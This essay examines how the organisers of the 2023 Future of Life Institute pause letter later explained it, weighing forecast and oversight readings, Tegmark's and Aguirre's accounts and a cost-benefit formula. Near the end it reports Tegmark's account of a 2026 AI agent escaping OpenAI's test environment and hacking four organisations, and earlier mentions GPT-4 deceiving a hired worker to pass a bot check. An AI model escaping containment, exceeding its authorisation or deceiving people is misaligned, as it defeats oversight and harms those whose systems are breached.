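# How the authors and signatories of the 2023 AI pause letter later explained it

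## What the 2023 letter asked for and what it claimed

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the businessman Elon Musk. No laboratory stopped, stronger models followed, and the letter gained a reputation as a false alarm.

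Organisers and signatories have since explained what they meant by the 2023 letter. Whether their explanations fit depends first on the text they signed, which is short. Later writers have not always summarised it accurately.

### The model, the institute and the signatures

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to write new text. This learning, called training, is a long computation done before any customer uses the model. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and offered it through ChatGPT, the chatbot it had launched the previous November. According to Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), the model scored highly on many academic tests but still made trivial mistakes of logic and sometimes invented facts. Commercial pressure was growing. Microsoft had invested $10 billion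 in OpenAI. Google had kept its own language models from the public until that year for ethical reasons, then apparently rushed out a competing chatbot, Bard.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found FLI in 2014. Its stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from extreme, large-scale risks. In March 2023 Tegmark was its president, and Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist, was its vice-president and the secretary of its board. Musk's foundation was a major donor.

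The letter became public about a week after its date. FLI first sent the text out under embargo, and press coverage began at the end of March. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March.

The number of signatories depends on the date and on what is counted. Gizmodo's early coverage reported more than 500 names. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) put the figure at over 1,100 in the headline *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported more than 30,000 that September in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and the counter on its website stood at 31,810 in August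 2026. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave the number as "over 30,000" under the date 31 March 2023, but Reuters found about 1,800 names that day, so FLI must have revised the newsletter afterwards.

Some accounts put the number of signatures above 50,000, far more than the public counter showed even three years later. The larger figure probably counts all the names submitted, including those FLI had not approved. Pranksters had found that they could add anyone to the list. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, for the outlet Pirate Wires, that the names of Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were near the top before the embargo ended. Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's was added. The Asia Business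 Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also lists the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the false entries. FLI responded with a notice that it was still collecting signatures but had stopped displaying new ones until its checks caught up, which left separate totals for names submitted and names approved.

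The false names do not include the people whose explanations matter most. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Musk had signed, and Tegmark vouched for the signatures of Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

### The charge of false alarm

The complaint against the letter is that its signatories warned of grave danger, the laboratories carried on, and the danger did not arrive, so the warning was wrong. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* makes a general version of this argument. It says people are "terrible at foresight", above all about apocalypses, and compares the call for a pause to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1963 odds of three to one against human survival to the end of the century and the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s. A later newsletter essay, *Where Did All the AI Doomers Go?*, calls March 2023 the month when "AI Panic Peaked", cites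 the letter as its first example, and says the warnings have since faded to "a murmur". Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* says the signatories warned that continuing without a break "would cause" profound risks.

That last paraphrase changes the original, in which FLI wrote that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose" such risks. The difference between the two verbs roughly matches the difference between two readings of the whole letter. On the *forecast reading*, the letter predicted serious danger from the next model after GPT-4. On the *oversight reading*, it objected to companies racing ahead without rules, outside checks or enough knowledge of the risks, whatever the next model turned out to do.

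What counts as evidence against the letter depends on whether it is read as a forecast or as a call for oversight. As an illustration, someone who in March 2023 put the chance of a disaster from the next model at 5% had good reason to want outside checks first, but still expected no disaster nineteen times out of twenty. A quiet year would be only weak evidence against that estimate, and much stronger evidence against an estimate of 80%. FLI's letter gave no such number, so an uneventful release refutes it only if the text amounts to a confident forecast in some other way. If the letter is read as a call for oversight, the signatories' case depends on whether laboratories were racing, whether outside checks were missing, and whether developers were unable to tell in advance what their models would do.

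Unlike the letter, Russell and Ehrlich each named a harm and the period in which it would occur, so we can tell that they were wrong.

### The text, passage by passage

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the letter with the sentence about "profound risks to society and humanity" and supported it in two notes. One lists twelve works, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to studies of bias and social harm in existing language models. The other cites press coverage in which Altman admitted to being "a little bit scared" and Demis Hassabis, the head of the DeepMind laboratory, urged caution. The sentence is a general claim about a class of systems, and FLI thought current systems were already entering that class. It slightly supports reading the letter as a forecast, since FLI asserted danger, but FLI did not single out the next model in it.

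FLI next quoted the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that thousands of scientists had endorsed in 2017, which say that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". It complained that this planning was not happening, and that laboratories were instead in an "out-of-control race" to build and release digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". This passage matches the oversight reading almost exactly. It fits the forecast reading poorly, because a drafter who holds that nobody can predict these systems is in a poor position to predict what the next one will do. A defender of the forecast reading could answer that unpredictability is itself the danger. That is fair, but it reduces the prediction to the much weaker claim that the next model might do harm and nobody could rule it out.

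Four questions follow, and they are the most quoted part of the letter:

- whether to let machines flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth";
- whether to automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones";
- whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us";
- whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

The questions about propaganda and jobs concern things people could already begin to do with the models of 2023. The questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control concern a much more distant future, and they are the best evidence for reading the letter as a forecast. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes just these two as the letter's "animating concern". Asking whether we should risk losing control of civilisation also presupposes that the risk is real. Still, FLI wrote that such minds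 "might eventually" replace people, and the passage doesn't give a date or tie that outcome to GPT-4's successor. In the next sentence, FLI made all four questions a matter of who should decide, writing that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

The letter then states its main rule, that laboratories should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This confidence must be "well justified" and must grow with the size of a system's possible effects. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that trains a model without this evidence beforehand breaks the rule even if the model turns out to be harmless. FLI claimed here that nobody had shown these systems to be safe, which is different from claiming that they are dangerous, so the passage fits the oversight reading.

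FLI quoted OpenAI to support its demand. In a recent statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task), OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The most advanced developers might also need to agree to limit the growth of compute, the computing power used to build models. FLI replied: "We agree. That point is now."

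The exchange is mainly about oversight, in the form of outside review before training and an agreement among competitors. The word "now" is harder to interpret. It is a judgement about timing, and a reader may reasonably ask why the moment had come unless the next system was likely to be dangerous. The reasons in the surrounding text are the race, the lack of planning, and the fact that models had become "human-competitive at general tasks", for which FLI cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and an early study that found "sparks" of AGI in it. These reasons all describe the present, but urging others to stop immediately still conveys alarm about what comes next.

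The letter asked all laboratories to pause "immediately" for at least six months. The pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Kahn noted that FLI had not explained how anyone would verify a pause or how to define a model's "power".

FLI also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to jointly write safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard borrowed from criminal trials. The note attached to that phrase cites a principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which is much easier to meet. Work on existing systems could continue, to make them more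 accurate, transparent and trustworthy. FLI described the request as "merely a stepping back from the dangerous race" towards ever larger models with "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear as models grow and that their developers did not plan.

In parallel, developers were to work with policymakers on rules, and FLI listed seven measures as a minimum:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
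- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- ways to mark AI-made content and trace its origin, and to track leaked models;
- a system of auditing and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

Most of these measures would take a legislature years. New agencies and liability rules would be a strange response to a catastrophe expected from a particular model within months, so the list favours the oversight reading. Oddly, the list also contains the letter's only unhedged prediction. FLI wrote of the "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". The prediction has no date and concerns AI in general.

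The letter ends hopefully, saying that humanity could enjoy a long "AI summer" in which it reaped the benefits of existing systems and gave society time to adapt. It says society has paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects", and a note lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or harmful) and eugenics. The comparison makes the letter more alarming, which supports reading it as a forecast of disaster. With cloning, though, governments and scientists held back without waiting for a disaster, and FLI wanted the same caution for AI.

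The letter does not give a date by which something bad would happen or specify a harm that the next model would cause. It therefore contains no prediction about GPT-4's successor that critics could hold FLI to.

The letter's threshold does give the critic some support. FLI could have asked for a halt at some level of ability, such as a model that can carry out a cyberattack unaided. It chose "more powerful than GPT-4", which covered any improvement on the best system then available. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* first quoted an early draft that asked for a pause on stronger systems "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". A spokesperson for OpenAI told Wired that the company was not training GPT-5, and the magazine later updated its article to match the final letter, noting that the draft had contained an error. So at least one drafter had a particular next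 model in mind. The phrase contains no claim about what GPT-5 would do, and someone who wants to stop a race between developers will naturally target the next model. But it helps explain why so many readers thought GPT-5 was the thing to fear.

### What the institute added in its FAQ

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) within days of the letter. The FAQ is dated 31 March 2023, which makes it one of the best records of what the organisers said before anyone could know what the next models would be like. But FLI called it "a live document" and said it would keep updating it, so some sentences may have been written after that date.

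In one answer, FLI addressed the lack of a definition for "more powerful". It wrote that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy" for a model's power, so a pause could apply to all runs above some threshold, though it did not name one. This would have made the request enforceable in principle, since a regulator can measure computation before a model exists but cannot measure its abilities until afterwards. The proxy also helps explain the choice of GPT-4 as the limit. A limit on computation restricts scale, and GPT-4 marked the largest scale people had experience with rather than a known point of danger.

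Asked what six months could achieve, FLI replied that its "central hope" was that the companies racing each other would use the pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It believed that the companies would like a pause but "might feel competitive pressure" to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead. This reasoning holds even if the next model is not dangerous, as long as a company that saw a reason to slow down would lose too much ground by doing so alone. FLI conceded that the wider governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but said the pause could help channel political will towards them.

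Other answers come closer to a forecast. FLI said it assumed that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Its examples of harm all came from existing systems. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could be made to propose biochemical weapons. OpenAI's safety documentation described how GPT-4, when prompted, had tricked a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. FLI offered no scenario for GPT-4's successor, and said of AI systems in general that "we don't know their upper bound".

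FLI's newsletter, dated the same day, has the same emphasis. In it, Akhil gave the "key message" as "Our societies need time to adapt" and wrote that nobody could know with certainty how close AGI was. The newsletter is weaker evidence than the letter itself because FLI clearly edited the page later, but nothing in it contradicts that emphasis.

According to the FAQ, FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other AI experts, and the heads of several non-profit groups concerned with AI. Everyone else "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in the drafting. FLI warned that its answers in the FAQ did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, and it admitted that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent". One academic, Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University,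 had asked FLI to remove his name a day after signing. Signatories can therefore say with authority why they signed, but Tegmark, Aguirre and their staff, and to a lesser degree the experts they consulted, are better sources on what the drafters intended.

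## Max Tegmark's account of why he organised the letter

Tegmark explained the letter's purpose at length in September 2023, when the six months FLI had asked for ran out and journalists asked what the letter had achieved. His main answer was that he had wanted to make it respectable to worry about AI in public, which doesn't fit either the forecast reading or the oversight reading very well.

### The interviews of September 2023

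In an interview published on 21 September, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. He said their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom", in which rivals would overtake anyone who stopped alone. FLI had already described the same collective-action problem in its FAQ in March. Slashdot's *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'*, which quotes the interview, also reports his hope that safety standards would turn the race into "a race to the top".

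*Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), published a day later by the news site Semafor, contains the fullest version of Tegmark's explanation. Asked what he had been trying to accomplish, Tegmark said that three years earlier most experts had thought AI with enough language and common knowledge to fool a person was decades away, and then GPT-4 arrived. Many people were anxious about this, he said, but kept quiet for fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". His "key goal" was to legitimise the anxiety, so that people felt safe discussing whether to carry on at full speed or slow some things down. When Albergotti pointed out that no pause had happened, Tegmark replied that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and that the public response had overwhelmed him. He gave MIT Technology Review much the same explanation that month.

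Tegmark did want a pause, even if he did not expect one. Later in the same conversation he told Albergotti that FLI had called for a halt to "ever more gigantic models" so that policymaking could catch up. He therefore gave two purposes for the letter: starting a conversation and giving regulators time. The letter could start a conversation by appearing with the right names on it, but it could give regulators time only if the laboratories complied. By September 2023 he could claim success only in starting the conversation. That is a reason to be a little wary when he ranks that purpose first, though not to doubt that he had it in mind.

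### How a letter could break a silence

Tegmark described what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly believes that few others do. A researcher who worries about AI takes colleagues' silence for lack of concern and says nothing either. The colleagues draw the same conclusion from the researcher's silence. This can last for years without anyone enforcing it.

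A hypothetical example shows how a letter might end this silence. Suppose that a field has 1,000 researchers and that 600 of them are worried, most of whom would speak up only after seeing at least 50 others do so. A few speak up anyway, but fewer than 50, so an outsider would think the field was calm. Now an organiser approaches the worried researchers privately and offers to publish all their names on the same day, so that no one has to go first. Once the list appears with more than 50 names, the rest of the 600 can join at little risk. FLI did something close to this when it gathered signatures under embargo, so that the letter's first public readers saw hundreds of names at once. Including eminent researchers such as Bengio also made it harder to accuse the signatories of ignorance.

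Political writers call this kind of change a shift in the Overton window, the range of opinions that people feel able to state in public without ridicule. The letter could cause this shift even if no one followed its recommendations.

The same reasoning explains why the letter was much less likely to stop the companies. Worried researchers lose their main reason for staying silent when they see 50 colleagues speak, and the silence ends by itself once enough people break it. But a company that sees all its rivals pause has more reason to carry on, because it would now pull ahead, so a pause needs someone to check and enforce it. This is probably the best defence of Tegmark's claim that he could expect the letter to get researchers to speak but not to make companies pause.

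In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay that TIME published on 25 April, Tegmark (2023) set out evidence of the silence he wanted the letter to break. He cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He contrasted this with a recent statement by present and past presidents of the largest AI society, who had endorsed work on a long list of AI risks but left out superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost any intellectual task. If both are representative, researchers were expressing in surveys a concern that their leaders would not put in a public statement.

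But in the same essay Tegmark attributed people's silence to fears that a letter does little to change. Technology companies feared regulation, and researchers feared losing funding, much of which came directly or indirectly from those companies. Someone who keeps quiet to protect a grant gains little from learning that a thousand colleagues are worried too. Learning this helps people who fear ridicule, but Tegmark has not shown how many kept quiet for that reason.

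Some of the most prominent people in the field had already spoken publicly about the danger. In a written statement published by Senator Schumer's office, Tegmark quoted Altman's remark of January 2023, two months before the letter, that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Tegmark has also credited the letter with getting people like Harari to speak, but Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, reported Harari's public warning on 24 March, several days before the press covered the letter. Harari signed the letter and may already have known of it by then, but he clearly did not need to see the published list of signatories before speaking.

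The mechanism also works whether or not the worry is correct. A list of names shows readers how many people are afraid, but a field can be afraid of the wrong thing. Tegmark's argument that the danger is real therefore needs separate support, which comes from forecasts.

### Hearings, a summit and the polls

Tegmark listed for Albergotti several signs that the letter had worked. The Senate had begun holding hearings, and politicians suddenly felt comfortable asking about the subject. People far outside AI were objecting to "tech bros" deciding the future. The British government had called the first international summit on AI safety for November, and a recent poll had found two-thirds of Americans in favour of some kind of pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, for which Aguirre rather than Tegmark was interviewed, also credited the letter with helping to "normalize" deep fears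 about AI. It noted that the White House had since drawn safety commitments from technology companies while regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their rules.

All of this followed the letter, but it also followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the spring of 2023 millions of people had used a chatbot that could write a passable essay, which was reason enough for a senator to call a hearing. European regulators had started work well before the letter. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, recorded a few hours before FLI published the letter, Tegmark was already complaining that companies were lobbying to have their models left out of the European Union's AI Act.

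In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and more than 350 others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A minister deciding whether to host a summit could easily have found this more persuasive than a letter from a non-profit institute, because the warning came from the people building the systems. Tegmark could answer that the letter had made it easier for them to sign. The letter came first, so this is possible, and it may well be true of some of the 350. It is less convincing for Altman, who had talked about the end of humanity before the letter.

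In an essay four weeks after the letter, Tegmark wrote that the most influential responses to the threat of superintelligence had been "denial, mockery, and resignation", and that the mainstream media, with rare exceptions, shied away from it. By his account, the silence about the risk he cared about most had continued after the first burst of publicity. Most of the change he celebrated in September must therefore have come between May and September, when the new models were spreading and company heads were issuing warnings of their own.

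The poll is limited evidence for Tegmark's claim that opinion had "really changed", because it measured views at one moment rather than before and after the letter. Pollsters had little reason to ask about a pause before someone proposed one, which suggests that the letter did have a smaller effect. FLI gave the public a concrete demand to support or oppose, and six months later journalists and pollsters were still organising their questions around it. The letter probably sped up and shaped a debate that the chatbots would have started anyway.

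Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm. He told Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers whose help they would need. Hoffman had a commercial interest in the AI race continuing, but his objection bears directly on how Tegmark expected the letter to work. If developers came to see worry about AI as a sign of belonging to a rival camp, a worried engineer at an AI laboratory might have found it harder to speak up after the letter than before.

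### Drug approval, computing clusters and liability

Because companies could not stop alone, Tegmark wanted governments to set conditions that would bind all of them. His model was the US Food and Drug Administration, which does not let a biotechnology company sell a medicine until the company has convinced the agency's experts that the drug is safe enough for its benefits to outweigh its risks. Tegmark told Albergotti that AI needed the same system, first in individual countries and then internationally, and that a company that took longer to demonstrate safety would have to wait longer. An agency would then be responsible for applying the letter's main rule, that laboratories should go ahead only when confident of good effects.

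Albergotti objected that regulators test a drug after someone has made it, whereas a sufficiently dangerous AI system might do its damage before it reached them. Tegmark instead compared AI development to work in a biosafety laboratory, since governments closely control research on a lethal airborne flu as well as the sale of any resulting product. Albergotti replied that a laboratory leak had killed many people anyway. (The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute.) Tegmark said that this called for stronger rules, and that the United States had none at all for AI. The biosafety comparison made his proposal much stricter. Approval before sale would let a company train any model it liked, but a biosafety regime would require permission for the training itself, which the letter had asked laboratories to suspend.

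To enforce such rules, a government has to know who is training which models. Tegmark proposed tracking the "massive GPU farms", warehouses of the specialised chips that companies use to train large models. He compared them to plutonium and enriched uranium, which states control because a bomb is hard to build without them. Few companies make the chips, and the sites use so much power that they are detectable from space. Chip makers would have to identify their big buyers, as banks do with customers.

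He also wanted the law to make companies liable when their systems kill people or cause massive harm. Albergotti asked whether a lawsuit would come too late. Tegmark agreed that it would in the case of extinction, but he expected many lesser disasters first and thought that liability for those would make companies more cautious before the larger risks arrived.

All three measures were on the letter's own list, so on policy Tegmark was explaining the letter as FLI had written it.

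Tegmark himself pointed out a weakness in the tracking proposal. When Albergotti asked whether he found it encouraging that developers were making models that ran on small computers, Tegmark said it was "even more scary", like a nuclear weapon that fits in a suitcase. He argued that powerful AI must be physically possible with far less hardware, since a human brain uses about 20 watts to do things GPT-4 could not. Developers were using huge clusters to make up for bad software, and would need them less as the software improved. If he was right, inspecting large data centres would work for an unknown period and then stop working. Drug regulators do not face this problem, because medicines do not become easier to make in secret each year.

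The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* (2023), which reports on the Guardian interview, quotes Tegmark as saying that "agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause", because no company could train a stronger model until it met them. The letter had proposed a pause of at least six months, but under this rule the pause would last until someone could show that the stronger model was safe, which might take a month or thirty years. Tegmark also wanted strict control over open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and compared releasing them to handing out blueprints for biological weapons.

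Tegmark and the researcher Steve Omohundro had proposed using mathematical proof to show that a model is safe. Developers would write down in a formal language how a system must behave in critical situations, then produce a proof that the program always behaves that way. In the Fridman interview, Tegmark had explained that checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people could use a simple checker they trust to accept or reject a system too complex for them to understand. The hard part is writing the specification, because human values are not expressed in a formal language. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged technical obstacles and expected progress in automated theorem proving to help.

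Tegmark answered the objection that China would race ahead during a pause by telling Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had, and would be terrified of one of them building a superintelligence that could overthrow it. He argued that each government would therefore restrain its own companies out of self-interest and negotiate with the others afterwards. This assumes that governments share his view of the danger. A government that thought superintelligence was unlikely, or expected to be able to control it, would have no such motive.

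### What he predicted in 2023

So far, Tegmark's account mostly supports the oversight reading, and adds breaking the silence as a second aim. His forecasts count against that reading. When Albergotti asked whether progress since the letter had been faster or slower than he expected, Tegmark said "About as expected" and added that the latest prediction for AGI was 2026, with superintelligence less than a year later according to Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts. He was "very humble" about dates, but company leaders and leading researchers had told him of timelines that had shrunk from decades to one or two years, and he thought it "quite likely that we're very close to it". He cited Alan Turing's 1951 argument that people should expect to lose control once machines outsmart them, and said that no one had convincingly refuted it.

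He had been saying this since the letter appeared. In the Fridman interview he argued that AGI would come much sooner than most AI safety researchers expected, because training a model simply to predict the next word had produced surprisingly general abilities, and because current models were so inefficient that small fixes could bring large gains without more data or hardware. He said safety research was not keeping pace, and he saw a coordinated global pause as the only chance to change that.

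The TIME essay is even more alarming. Tegmark compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have already spotted, and called it a more short-term problem than climate change or "most people's retirement planning". He relied on an old argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Each round would need fewer people, and Tegmark thought the time AI took to double in power might fall from years to weeks or hours. He argued that a superintelligence whose goals differed from ours could then wipe us out as a side effect, much as people drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating rhinos.

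It is fair to judge Tegmark by these forecasts. The shortest timelines he relayed, one year from September 2023, passed without any agreement that AGI had arrived. The 2026 date is harder to judge. In TIME he defined AGI as AI that can learn and perform most intellectual tasks that people can, including AI development, and informed people can disagree about whether the systems of late 2026 meet that definition. His claim about retirement planning concerns a period that still has decades left.

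He doesn't say in any of them, though, that GPT-4's successor would be dangerous. In TIME he even called it naive to assume that the fastest route from AGI to superintelligence was to train ever larger language models, which would be odd if he thought the next large language model was the threat. He told Albergotti that the companies were driving at full speed towards a cliff covered in thick fog, so that "nobody knows exactly where the edge is". If so, there is good reason to pause even without predicting that the next model will be disastrous.

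Tegmark's argument for a pause depends on whether AGI could arrive before governments can build an agency to oversee it. The case is strong if AGI may be three years away and the agency would take five, but there is no case for stopping anyone now if AGI is forty years away, because legislatures could build the agency at their usual pace. Tegmark said nearly this in April 2023, when he explained that the pause would allow "safety standards and plans to be put in place" so that wisdom could keep ahead of the technology's power. Someone who rejected his forecast of when AGI might arrive could therefore accept every complaint in the letter about racing and missing rules and still see no need for an emergency halt.

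Tegmark's September account partly matches what he said in the spring. He had already made the point about competition in almost the same terms, saying that "No player can pause alone", and he had called a broad conversation "the first step toward deflecting the asteroid". But in April he gave safety standards as the purpose of the pause, whereas in September he said his key goal for the letter was to legitimise fear. He also said in September that he had never expected an immediate pause. He did not say this in the essay, where he noted only that neither Altman nor Hassabis had agreed to one. In the Fridman interview he thought that enough public pressure could slow the race, which is compatible with low hopes for the following six months but does not show that he had them. Whether it was candid to ask for a pause he did not expect remains open.

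### From giant models to superintelligence

Since 2023 Tegmark has continued to describe a race and propose the same remedy, but he has changed what he wants to stop. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2024, he offered a choice between using AI to solve real-world problems and building a general intelligence that people could not control. Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025) quotes him as saying in June 2024 that we are "much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than how to control it. In October 2025 he explained a new FLI statement on The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He also defended it in a debate with the policy writer Dean Ball on The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. The statement asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad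 scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

Unlike the 2023 letter, the new demand has no six-month term and no threshold tied to a particular product. Those two features led people to read the letter as a prediction about GPT-5. The new demand also openly addresses what Tegmark had described in TIME as the elephant in the room. The letter had mentioned minds that might "outsmart" us in one of its four questions.

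His view of the companies has hardened too. In April 2023 he wrote that he truly believed their leaders had the best intentions, but that competition made it hard to act on them. In an interview with TechCrunch in early 2026, which AIChief republished in reworded form, he traced the industry's troubles to its decision years earlier to resist binding regulation. The two positions are compatible, and he was already criticising lobbyists in 2023. But executives who fought rules that would also have bound their rivals are partly responsible for the competitive pressure they say they face.

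By the summer of 2026, the silence Tegmark had described had mostly ended. In July, CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that Altman and other leaders said they supported pacing the technology's advance. In September, ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) covered new warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The same month, Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported Tegmark's view that concern was finally breaking through in Washington after a bipartisan Senate briefing. In 2023 he had cited Senate hearings as proof that the letter had worked, but three years of mainstream public concern had not produced the "FDA for AI" he was still asking for.

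Tegmark also pointed to an incident that summer, when an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, broke out of OpenAI's internal test environment. He told Democracy Now! in July that the agent had worked on a task for four and a half days, hacked its way onto the open internet, and then broken into four other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. He thought this showed that AI systems now have goals of their own and pursue them in the world.

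The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disagreed with him about this in a debate filmed by the New York Post. Both had been optimists when they appeared together on the Seattle radio station KUOW in 2017, where Tegmark asked for "more focus on the upside". In *Etzioni on AI*, published in October, Etzioni (2026) describes a split over whether the breakout was a case of rogue AI or of human error. Tegmark's own description is consistent with both, since the agent was pursuing a task that OpenAI had given it and went far beyond what anyone had authorised. If the fault lay mainly with the people who set up the test, better containment might be enough, and there is less reason to halt the training of stronger models. Outside inspection would be useful in either case. Both men agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

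## Anthony Aguirre's account and the institute's later statements

Tegmark explained the letter mainly by its effect on public debate. Aguirre, FLI's executive director by autumn 2023, has kept closer to the reasons in its text. In *The Pause Letter*, published on 22 March 2024, a year after the date on the 2023 letter, Aguirre (2024) explained why FLI had wanted developers to stop before anyone had evidence that the next model was dangerous.

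### Experiments with unknown results

Aguirre's central point came from the letter's title, which referred to "giant AI experiments", he said, "because that's what they are". He said the people who build the models "do not know what capabilities, or risks" the next generation will have, only that both will be greater than today's, perhaps much greater. In his view, even companies that take safety seriously keep experimenting and consider a pause only when the results are "manifestly dangerous". He compared this to braking when the front wheels are already over the edge of a cliff.

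Aguirre was repeating the letter's complaint about unpredictability, and he was also sure that the risks would grow with each generation.

The comparison with a car assumes there is a cliff ahead, and without one the driver has no reason to brake. Aguirre's argument still holds if the cliff is uncertain, provided that even a small chance of one outweighs the harm from stopping. He gave no figures, but it is easy to work out how small that chance could be and still justify stopping.

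### When a pause is worth its cost

Let C be the cost of a pause, L the loss if a catastrophe happens, p the probability that carrying on leads to one, and r the share of that risk that the pause would remove. The pause then prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, and it is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L).

Suppose the pause would do one unit of harm (C = 1), a catastrophe would do a thousand (L = 1,000), and the pause would remove a tenth of the risk (r = 0.1). The threshold is then 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from the next model at 2% expects the pause to prevent two units of harm and cause one, so they can sign the letter while thinking the next model is 98% likely to be harmless.

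One harmless release should barely change the mind of someone who thinks a 2% risk from each new model and a 0.1% risk are equally likely. The probability they give the higher figure should fall from 50% to 49.5%. After ten harmless releases it should be 45%, and after fifty, 28%. Each uneventful release is therefore only weak evidence against the warning. It is weaker still if the risk grows with each generation, as Aguirre expected, because early models then provide little evidence about later ones.

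The trouble with the formula is that a large enough L will justify almost anything. With L at 1,000,000, the threshold drops to 0.001%, and few developers could show that a powerful new technology was safer than that. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposes a standard of this kind, arguing that AI's benefits could justify the risks only if the risks were negligible, for example under 0.001% per century, because "extinction is forever".

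A defender of the pause can reply that large stakes count on both sides. A pause might also raise the chance of catastrophe, for example by giving the lead to a more reckless developer, and that possibility must be multiplied by the same enormous L. The probability also needs support beyond the fact that nobody can rule it out. Aguirre relied on company leaders, who had acknowledged the risks in interviews and Senate hearings, and Tegmark had cited a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. These are only opinions, but the 10% estimate is far above 0.001%.

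Delay may also do much more harm than losing business. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom, whose earlier book FLI cited in the letter, counts only the interests of people who already exist, and on that basis finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In the example above, raising C from 1 to 50 raises the threshold from 1% to 50%.

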